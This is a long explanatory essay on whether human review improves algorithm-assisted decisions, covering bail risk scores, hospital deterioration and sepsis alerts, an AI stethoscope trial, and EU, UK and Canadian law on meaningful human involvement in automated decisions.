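One study of courts makes both comparisons. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. When someone first appears in court there after an arrest, a judge can release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends cash bail or a signature bond. The judge saw the PSA in a random half of 1,891 cases.

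The judge's mistakes are hard to count because nobody learns how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, a problem known as selective labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this using *potential outcomes*, meaning what a person would do under each decision the judge could make, including the one she did not choose. They call cash bail unnecessary if the person would have committed no new crime on a signature bond.

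Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who then commit no crime. With it, she gives them to 620. Because people are randomly assigned to the two groups, about the same number in each, *N*, would commit no crime if released. She therefore sets unnecessary bail for *N* − 600 people without the PSA and *N* − 620 with it. Nobody knows *N*, but it cancels out when we subtract, so the PSA must have prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions.

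The real trial found no such benefit. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases when she could not see it, and about 5.6 percentage points less often when she could. Seeing it did not significantly change her overall error rate or the rate of either kind of mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had also reported little overall effect in earlier data from the trial, with hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

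Comparing the judge with the PSA alone takes another step because the PSA never decided a case. Where the two agree, their mistakes are the same. Where the PSA recommended bail but the judge did not set it, the person's later behaviour shows which decision was right. The remaining cases are those where the judge set bail against the PSA's recommendation, and how those people would have behaved without bail is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the result once assuming that all of them would have offended and once assuming that none would have, which gives a range. The range is narrow enough to be useful because, when the two disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

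On its own, the PSA would have imposed clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge. There was no clear difference in how many people each would have released who then committed a crime. So whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. She did clearly better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Many people would consider unnecessary bail the less serious mistake, and for them the result is ambiguous. The PSA did not do clearly better under any weighting the researchers tried.

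Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, a language model, the facts that the PSA uses. It too was harsher than the judge, but this is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

The results are interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. A more serious limit is that the trial involved only one judge. The 1,891 cases are enough to measure her decisions fairly precisely, but they can't be used to estimate how much other judges differ from her. If she was unusually good at her job, the PSA could do little to improve her decisions, and she could easily outperform it.

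### Most judges override badly

Judges differ a great deal in how well they override an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study compares judges who have the algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it cannot show whether judges would do better without it.

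Comparing error rates alone could have been unfair to lenient or strict judges. If a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and the algorithm would release 500, more of the people she releases will probably get into trouble, even if she is good at judging risk. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* explains that the researchers therefore set the algorithm to match each judge's release rate. In this example, the 700 people she released are compared with the 700 the algorithm rates as safest.

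The difference between a score's threshold and its ranking helps to reconcile the two bail studies. The PSA did worse than the Wisconsin judge largely because it recommended cash bail too often. A court could fix that by raising the threshold, without changing how the PSA ranks people. Angelova and colleagues tested the ranking, and most judges could not improve on it. The Wisconsin judge may also be like the 10% who could, but one judge's results are not enough to tell.

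A court with enough cases to tell which judges override risk scores well would do better to identify them than to forbid all overrides. A ban would prevent many bad decisions, but also the good ones made by the best judges.

The way courts present a prediction can also influence judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied judges in Kentucky, who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, presumably because official advice gives her some protection from blame. This finding does not show that recommendations improve decisions.

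### When staff know more and want more

The most obvious similarity among the better reviewers is that they have information the software lacks. The Colorado software used a family's history but not the new allegation, so the team always knew something important that the score did not reflect. The county had deliberately limited the software's information, partly to remind staff that their own work mattered. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the best judges made more use of relevant private information and that the others overreacted to striking events.

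Private information is not enough, because the weaker judges presumably had some too. Staff also have to know which of their information the score leaves out. Colorado's social workers knew what went into the score, so they could avoid counting a family's history twice. A judge who sees "high risk" and then reads about a long criminal record may treat the record as a second reason for bail, although the score already includes it.

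Discussion may help with this. Teams in Colorado had to reach a unanimous decision, and any member could point out that a score was high only because of events years ago. A judge usually has nobody to correct her if one shocking detail misleads her. The evidence is suggestive at best. Larger teams in Colorado seemed to reduce some disparities more, but nobody assigned team sizes at random. The benefit was also greater in discussions of at least 15 minutes, but those were probably harder cases, and the time itself may have made no difference. The county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied also had team discussions, without any clear benefit.

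Staff can also do better than a score by pursuing a wider goal than the outcome it predicts. Suppose Cara has a 40% chance of serious harm, which a visit would reduce to only 38% because the agency already sees her family every week. Dan has a 15% chance, which a visit would reduce to 5%. A risk score would rank Cara first, but visiting Dan would prevent five times as much harm. Such cases may be common. In Colorado, the agency had already investigated, within the past year, 30% of the children with the highest score.

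Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose that the software use a score that accounts for what would happen if staff intervene as well as if they do not. An agency can decide how much each outcome matters. But estimating the effect of a visit is much harder than predicting harm, because nobody sees the same child both with and without a visit.

Reviewers are also harder to evaluate when they have a wider goal. A judge might release a mother of three instead of a slightly less risky defendant because jail would leave her children without a parent. A study that counts only misconduct would record this as a worse choice. Some of the 90% may have had reasons like this, but such reasons seem less likely to explain most of their overrides, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also fairer.

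## Do alerts to doctors and nurses change what happens to patients?

The results of randomised trials of hospital alerts range from fewer deaths to more deaths. An alert can help a patient only if it fires early enough, gives staff information they don't already have, reaches someone who can act, and leads to a treatment that works.

Suppose 100 patients on a hospital's wards are heading for a crisis. The alert fires in time for 60 of them, but staff already know about 45 of those. Someone able to act responds to ten of the other 15, and treatment saves two of the ten. The software has detected 60% of the 100 patients, and its alerts have led to 2% being saved. If a better algorithm fired in time for 90 patients and the other proportions stayed the same, its alerts would lead to three being saved.

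### One hour's warning or eleven

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut's Yale New Haven Health system. It measured how long before a patient died on the ward or was transferred to intensive care each score first crossed a high-risk threshold. The median was one hour for Epic's index, eight hours for NEWS (which a nurse can work out by hand) and 11 hours for eCART, a machine learning score. At least one of the researchers works for AgileMD, the company that sells eCART.

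The one-hour figure for the Epic index is low mostly because Edelson and colleagues counted zero hours of warning for each patient the index never flagged. At this threshold the Epic index missed 46% of the events and eCART missed 24%. Of the patients the Epic index did flag, about 93% had at least an hour's warning, and nearly half had 39 hours or more.

At a lower threshold the order reversed, with a median warning time of 31 hours for the Epic index and 22 for eCART. But at that threshold the Epic index flagged a third of all patients, while eCART flagged a fifth. Very early warnings are also of limited use if the patient still looks well, since the doctor may be able to do nothing except check again later. Edelson and colleagues note that nobody knows how much warning is ideal, though earlier studies suggest that moving patients to intensive care within four to six hours of the first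 danger signs may help.

### Telling staff what they already know

In a randomised trial by Downing and colleagues (2019), 35% of patients got new antibiotics within three hours when staff could see a sepsis alert, compared with 37% when they could not. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a similar result from a trial of a septic shock alert by Scott and colleagues, in which 39.0% of patients got early treatment with the alert and 38.9% without it. The alert also made no material difference to how soon patients got antibiotics.

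Results like these don't show whether staff ignored a useful warning or were already treating the patients it flagged. The second explanation is often plausible. In SCREEN, a large sepsis trial published in JAMA in 2025, some wards ran the alert silently, and staff there gave new antibiotics to 72% of the patients who would have triggered it, according to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews. The alert could still have led staff to treat some of those patients sooner, but it would not have changed the decision to treat most of them.

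Doctors are more likely to learn something new from an alert if it draws on information they find hard to interpret. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Software read the patients' heart tracings and warned the physicians about patients at high risk of dying. Fewer patients died in the group with warnings.

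### A benefit that appears only after adjustment

SCREEN tested a much simpler alert on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert fired when a patient's record showed at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes the design of the SCREEN trial. For the first two months, the alert ran silently on all 45 wards. The researchers then planned to make it visible on another five wards every two months, in a random order, until every ward had it. This lets them compare each ward before and after the alert became visible. But most of the visible alerts come late in the trial, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the alert. The COVID-19 pandemic was one such change, since SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021.

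Across 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was visible and 3.1% when it was silent. After the researchers adjusted for time and for differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% *lower* with the visible alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). These made-up figures show how both results can be true:

| | Silent alert | Visible alert |
|---|---|---|
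| First half of the trial | 160 of 8,000 died (2.0%) | 32 of 2,000 died (1.6%) |
| Second half of the trial | 60 of 2,000 died (3.0%) | 192 of 8,000 died (2.4%) |
| Whole trial | 220 of 10,000 died (2.2%) | 224 of 10,000 died (2.2%) |

In each half, the visible alert cuts deaths by a fifth. The benefit disappears from the totals because most patients with visible alerts arrived when everyone was more likely to die. Something similar seems to have happened in SCREEN, where 11.8% of patients in the visible group had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2% in the silent group. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but the result depends heavily on whether that adjustment was correct.

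The 15% figure also looks large compared with the extra treatment patients got. If it is correct, the alert saved about 165 lives. On wards where staff could see the alert, 4,299 patients triggered it. Compared with the rates on silent wards, about 370 more of them got new antibiotics and about 330 more got intravenous fluids within 12 hours. Even if no patient was in both groups, the extra treatment would have had to save nearly one in four of the people who got it. Staff may also have treated some patients sooner or watched them more closely, which these counts don't include. Still, the smallest effect in the confidence interval, about 70 lives saved, seems easier to believe.

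The visible alert was also associated with more emergency calls for cardiac arrest (24% higher odds), more new dialysis (20%) and more *C. difficile* infections (30%), which affect the bowel and can be triggered by antibiotics. These figures come from the same kind of adjustment as the lower death rate, so anyone who accepts that benefit has reason to take these increases seriously too. Some of the extra dialysis could have occurred because patients who would otherwise have died lived long enough to need it.

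### Turning nurses' worry into a score

A nurse who is worried about a patient often changes the patient's care before she calls a doctor. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires it only every six. Another nurse might hold back a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is slower than usual. The CONCERN early warning system uses such patterns to give each patient a green, yellow or red score every hour. The score appears on the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in, so it doesn't interrupt them.

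The nurse may learn little from a score based on her own concern, but the doctor can learn much more from it because he or she might not have noticed the extra checks.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, report a trial in four American hospitals, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. They randomly assigned 37 units to display the CONCERN score and 37 to continue as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths in the group with the score and 265 in the slightly smaller usual-care group. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the score, or one death avoided for every 250 patients according to NEJM Journal Watch. They also report that stays were 11.2% shorter, but the reduction is closer to 9% based on their own averages of 6.6 and 7.2 days and their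 adjusted ratio of 0.914.

The death count includes only patients who died without first having sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Another 2,089 patients in the group with the score and 2,083 in the usual-care group had one of those events first, and some of them surely died later. If 15% of them died in each group, the overall death rates would be about 1.5% with the score and 2.1% with usual care. That is still a large benefit, but the reduction would be 28% instead of around 40% in the unadjusted counts.

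Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who got a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. A red score might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient's family, and the patient would then be excluded from the results. The score would seem to have saved people who had died. The trial is good evidence that displaying the score helped, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

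Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that earlier transfers gave doctors time to rescue patients, which is consistent with the fall in deaths. A hospital with no free intensive care beds might not get the same benefit.

CONCERN also depends on nurses continuing to use their own judgement. If they relied on a green score and stopped making extra checks, the software would lose the information that turns the score red. The researchers had planned to update the model every three months, partly because nurses might change how they kept records. After an interim analysis at the first site, they concluded that no update was necessary.

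### Who gets the message

Sending an alert to another person can speed up treatment. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which the software put a warning in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The median time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 days to 24.1. The study tested the warning and the notification together, so it can't show how much the pharmacist contributed.

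At RWJBarnabas Health, alerts go to the rapid response team. Deaths among high-risk patients there fell 18% after it introduced the Epic index, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*. Response teams attended 37.5% of those patients' stays, up from 25.3%. The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. The hospitals had also trained staff, and a senior author quoted in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* credits "the partnership around the algorithm" for the lower death rate.

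Another American hospital used the Epic index to prompt a short meeting between the patient's nurse and doctor. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients who scored just above the threshold for a meeting with those who scored just below it. These patients are about equally ill, so for people near the threshold the comparison is almost as good as random assignment. The share who had a response team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower among those just above the threshold.

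The good result at RWJBarnabas came with more response team calls, while Gallo and colleagues counted fewer calls as a success. Both could be right, because patients at RWJBarnabas got help through the call, while the meeting at the other hospital was supposed to make the call unnecessary. But calls would also fall if the meeting simply replaced them and patients did no better. Counting what staff do is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether patients survived.

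### When there is little to do

Staff may respond to an alert but have no very effective treatment to offer, as happens with alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The software looks for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. By the time creatinine rises, the injury has already happened, and doctors can do little more than treat the cause, manage the patient's fluids and stop drugs that might make the injury worse.

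*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more consultations with kidney specialists, more dialysis and less use of a group of painkillers that can harm the kidneys. With alerts, kidney injuries were less likely to get worse, but patients were no less likely to die.

In one trial, the alerts may have done harm. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* describes a randomised trial by Wilson and colleagues in six American hospitals, in which results varied widely between hospitals. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, death rates in the non-teaching hospitals of a 2021 trial were higher with alerts than with usual care. This doesn't prove that the alerts caused deaths, because a subgroup of a trial can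 have worse results by chance. But a hospital shouldn't assume that an extra warning is harmless, because doctors may respond by giving too much fluid, starting unnecessary dialysis or giving another patient less attention.

### Stethoscopes that doctors stopped using

An alert can't help if staff don't use the device that produces it. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 British GP practices to get AI stethoscopes and 109 to continue as usual. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals and reports whether the patient may have heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or valve disease. Over the next year, practices with the stethoscopes diagnosed heart failure no more often than the others (rate ratio 0.94,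 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

The 972 clinicians who used the stethoscopes recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each in a year. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using them or used them infrequently. One of the lead researchers said this was because the device added steps and did not connect well with patient records. Two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to further tests, which may also have discouraged some doctors.

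Early news reports were far more positive because they used a different analysis of the same trial. It compared patients whom doctors had examined with the stethoscope to similar patients in the other practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure and 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation.

This is weaker evidence because the lottery decided which practices got stethoscopes, but the doctors decided which patients to examine. Suppose 10% of breathless patients and 1% of other patients have heart failure, and a doctor uses the new stethoscope only on breathless patients. She will diagnose heart failure ten times as often in those patients as in the others, even if the stethoscope doesn't help her detect it. Researchers can look for comparison patients of the same age with the same illnesses, but a patient's breathlessness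 that morning may not be recorded. The statistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the comparison patients needed only one face-to-face consultation, not necessarily a heart examination. The researchers could link records for only about half of the people examined.

Doctors used the stethoscope on fewer than 2% of the 700,000 registered patients, even if every examination was of a different person, so a benefit to those examined could be too small to detect in the whole group. The trial shows that giving practices the stethoscopes did not help, but it leaves open whether patients benefit from being examined with one.

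*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has a similar problem. The study compared flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with all other flagged patients, whom it called the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among the patients who got a response. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would presumably be counted under usual care, so responding would appear to prevent cardiac arrests even if it had no effect.

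### What the staff's judgement added

Most of these trials compare staff who see an alert with staff who don't. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues' (2026) *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* made this comparison for a screen that uses bedside monitor signals to display each patient's risk of an emergency. Such trials measure the combined effect of the alert and the staff's response. If fewer patients die, staff may have been good at picking out the alerts that mattered, or patients might have done even better if staff had acted on every alert. The alert may have been useless if patient outcomes don't change, but staff may also have dismissed correct alerts.

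A trial with three groups of wards could separate the effect of the alert from the effect of staff judgement. The first group would have no visible alert, the second would let staff decide how to respond, and in the third the response team would visit every patient who triggered the alert. Suppose that out of every 1,000 patients who trigger it, 50 die on the wards with no visible alert, 42 where staff decide and 40 where the team always visits. The alert would be well worth having, because even with staff deciding, eight fewer patients would die. Letting staff decide would result in two more deaths than visiting everyone, but if they sent the team to only 300 of the 1,000 patients, it would also save 700 visits. Whether that is better overall depends on what the team could do for other patients in that time.

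A hospital could get part of the answer more cheaply by sending the team to a random half of the patients whose alerts staff have dismissed. If those patients do better than the other half, staff are dismissing alerts they should act on. Few of these patients will die if staff are good at judging which alerts to dismiss, so the hospital would need to include a very large number of patients or measure a more common outcome, such as unplanned transfers to intensive care. Transfers are a less reliable measure because a visit from the team can lead to one.

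## What does the law count as real human involvement?

Suppose software rejects 200 loan applications a day, and the law forbids lenders from letting software decide alone. A lender could pay an employee to click "confirm" 200 times. If that counted as human involvement, applicants would lose the law's protection. Courts and regulators therefore have to define what a reviewer must do for her involvement to count.

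### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

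In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied this rule to a decision that involved two companies. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it would not disclose which facts it used or how much weight it gave them because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

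The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If it had ruled otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the score to OQ, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender generally would not know how the score worked.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result rests on a finding of fact. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The ruling sets no percentage, and whether a bank meets this standard can depend on which cases a court counts. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications. It refuses 98 of the 100 applicants with low scores, and also 200 of the other 900 for reasons such as unstable work. Its decisions match the scores in 98% of the low-score cases but only about 80% of all cases (798 of 1,000), so the overall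 figure makes the bank look more independent of low scores than it is.

A high refusal rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove that loan officers simply followed the score, because careful officers might have refused most of those 98 people anyway. It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to an organisation that uses a score it calculated itself. The CJEU was worried about a gap between the company that calculates a score and the company that acts on it, but a job centre with its own software does both.

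### What Uber could not show

Four drivers went to court after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software flagged possible fraud and that two employees on its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal rules required them to consider facts beyond the software's information.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". This translation is given by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. A lower court had accepted Uber's account of the reviews.

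The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him or her before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible. The distinction is sensible because an interview can give a reviewer information that the software lacks. But that driver lost the account too, and a company could briefly interview every driver without ever changing a decision. Stronger evidence would be cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its final decision on the conversation. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court had no examples or figures for such cases.

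The ruling pressures the organisation to keep proof of what its reviewers do. Faragher (2023) reports in *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers* that a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in October 2023 for failing to comply with the ruling.

Adding a reviewer may not be practical for every decision. In a newer Dutch case, WIE International claims that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation also breach Article 22. A reviewer who could spend a day investigating a fraud report could hardly approve each ride offer while a passenger waits.

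### Effective oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

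Baum and Laux argue that this differs from the involvement that Article 22 is usually taken to require. Article 22 is about whether a person takes part in the decision, while Article 14 is about whether someone can correct it. Suppose a lender's software refuses loans automatically while a trained supervisor watches and can reverse any refusal. Her oversight might satisfy Article 14, but the refusals she leaves alone could still be solely automated under Article 22. If an untrained clerk must instead approve every refusal, but cannot tell a good one from a bad one, the clerk's involvement might satisfy Article 22 but not Article 14.

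The AI Act covers authority well but information less well, because a reviewer can understand the software perfectly and still know nothing about the claimant beyond the score. Neither article mentions time, although "necessary support" could include it. The provision on automation bias probably won't achieve much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that even training does not prevent that bias.

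The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In the face-matching experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers accepted about 20% of the hardest false matches and about two-thirds of genuine ones. If two such reviewers made mistakes independently, they would both accept only 4% of those false matches, but also only 44% of the genuine ones. But people tend to find the same faces difficult, so a second reviewer would probably lower both rates by less. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, border control and asylum work, where a false match can do great harm.

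None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring system indefinitely without meeting Article 14, as long as nobody substantially redesigns it.

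### Rejected with a glance

Article 22A of the UK GDPR now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the software doesn't count, because that happens long before anyone decides about a particular applicant.

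The ICO applied this test to employers that use software to score job applicants. Most employers thought their managers made the decisions, but the ICO found that managers concentrated on high scorers and were unlikely to review the answers of low scorers. In its example, a manager trained to review every score studies the "green" candidates but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated, even though the manager made the final click.

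One recruitment round can therefore contain both kinds of decision. Suppose software marks 500 applications as 50 green, 100 amber and 350 red, and a manager reviews only the green and amber ones. The other 70% of applicants have had an automated decision, though she might have spent two days on her review and honestly feel that she did the work herself. Giving each red application three minutes would take another 17 and a half hours.

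The ICO lets employers either involve a person properly in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law requires for them. British employers therefore have less reason than EU employers to pretend that a person is involved. Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, as the CJEU reads it, a solely automated decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. A British employer that admits that it automates decisions can often keep doing so, although it still has to pay for the safeguards.

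The ICO's approach also suits ranked lists better than a test of how often reviewers disagree with the system overall. A manager may reject many candidates rated green, and so appear independent, without considering anyone at the bottom of the list.

### A human makes the final decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making governs federal agencies. Its 2021 version required "specific human intervention points" in decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, and stated that "the final decision must be made by a human" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). This wording specifies who decides, but not what that person must know or consider. Read literally, it would allow an official to approve 50 cases with one click.

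A Washington State law sets a stricter standard, requiring "meaningful human review" when government bodies use facial recognition to make high-impact decisions. American disputes over health insurance have depended partly on a different source of law. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth rest on its promise that clinicians would make the decisions.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges to exercise discretion, so the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

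Green considers this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If it may only accompany sentences that judges would have passed anyway, there is no reason to use it. The criticism is fair to the court's reason for upholding the sentence, but less convincing as an objection to the general rule, because a score can decide a close case without being the only consideration. The harder problem is that judges may not know how much a score has influenced them, so a judge's assurance that she would have passed the same sentence without it is weak evidence.

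### Does any of these laws ask for results?

| Rule | What it demands of the reviewer | Evidence that review improves outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence on the decision, which the organisation may have to demonstrate | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system, with competence, training, authority and support | Oversight must be "effective", but the articles set no test |
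| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Real consideration before the decision takes effect, with power to change it | Not required |
| Canada's directive (2021 wording) | Making the final decision | Not required |

Article 14 comes closest to an answer. It says that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a reviewer who never catches a mistake is not achieving that aim, but a provider could argue that a clear manual and an override button are enough. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying the article, which could settle the matter. Until then, McClune (2026) has some reason to complain, in *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says exactly how to comply.

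The figures missing from the Uber case would have been useful, but they would have shown only that review sometimes changed a decision. Alice, the reviewer from the earlier example, changed nearly 5% of the system's outputs and increased the number of errors. She could still satisfy every rule in the table if she had the right training and authority and considered each case.

Some official guidance could even favour her over Ben, who made fewer but better changes. Green notes that several documents warn organisations that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. An organisation worried about this could encourage more overrides without checking whether they were right.

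### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it.

The "meaningful" policies generally call for reviewers who are free to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that people who are free to disagree often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. People shown a risk score tend to give risk more weight than other considerations, often without noticing. In one evaluation he cites, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

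Green's second argument is that oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. If staff cannot reliably correct the algorithm, promising their review makes the system seem safer without making it so. He thinks an agency that expects reviewers to override its software constantly should fix the software or stop using it.

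He proposes that agencies justify a high-stakes algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would first have to show that using the algorithm is acceptable at all, since a system that violates people's rights would remain unacceptable even if it were more accurate. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people alone should make it. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly handle decisions that need little discretion. In the remaining cases, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

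The agency would also have to test people and the algorithm together. Green suggests experimenting first with members of the public, then with the professionals who would do the job, and continuing to monitor after adoption. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. In 2022 he found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together beforehand, though some required tests of the algorithm's own accuracy and fairness.

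### Should agencies have to prove it first?

Even when human review does not improve accuracy, people may be owed a hearing and someone to hold to account for the answer. Green accepts that some decisions need individual human judgement, and he does not propose letting algorithms decide alone. The right to a hearing would justify a conversation like the one Uber had with the fourth driver, but not a reviewer's click that the driver never hears about.

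A right to request human review after a decision is also of limited use, since many people don't know about it or lack the means to use it. Few Medicare Advantage patients appealed denials, even though most appeals succeeded. A successful appeal may also come too late for someone who needs care urgently.

Field studies since 2022 suggest that Green is too pessimistic about human oversight in general. In the Colorado trial, children seemed to fare better when social workers could see a risk score, and handing the decision to the software would probably not have helped them much more. Other results support him, such as the bail study, in which most judges did badly when they overrode the algorithm. Reviewers evidently help in some settings and do harm in others, which strengthens the case for testing oversight in each setting.

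Green wants the evidence before adoption, but the Colorado trial was possible only because the county was already using the tool, at least for a random half of families. Laboratory studies could be done before adoption, but they would be a less reliable guide to how busy staff behave. It would be better to let an agency start with a limited randomised trial and make wider use depend on the results.

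His proposal also requires more proof for the new system than for the existing one, although Allegheny County found that staff can choose badly without a score. Keeping a poor process for three years while an agency gathers evidence can also do harm. Extra caution makes more sense for a system like Robodebt, which could produce hundreds of thousands of wrong debts before anyone stopped it.

Public approval can't replace a test, because a council's vote to approve a system doesn't show whether reviewers will notice the system's mistakes. But approval does make the agency's leaders responsible for the choice, which is one of Green's main aims.

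### Who is liable when review fails?

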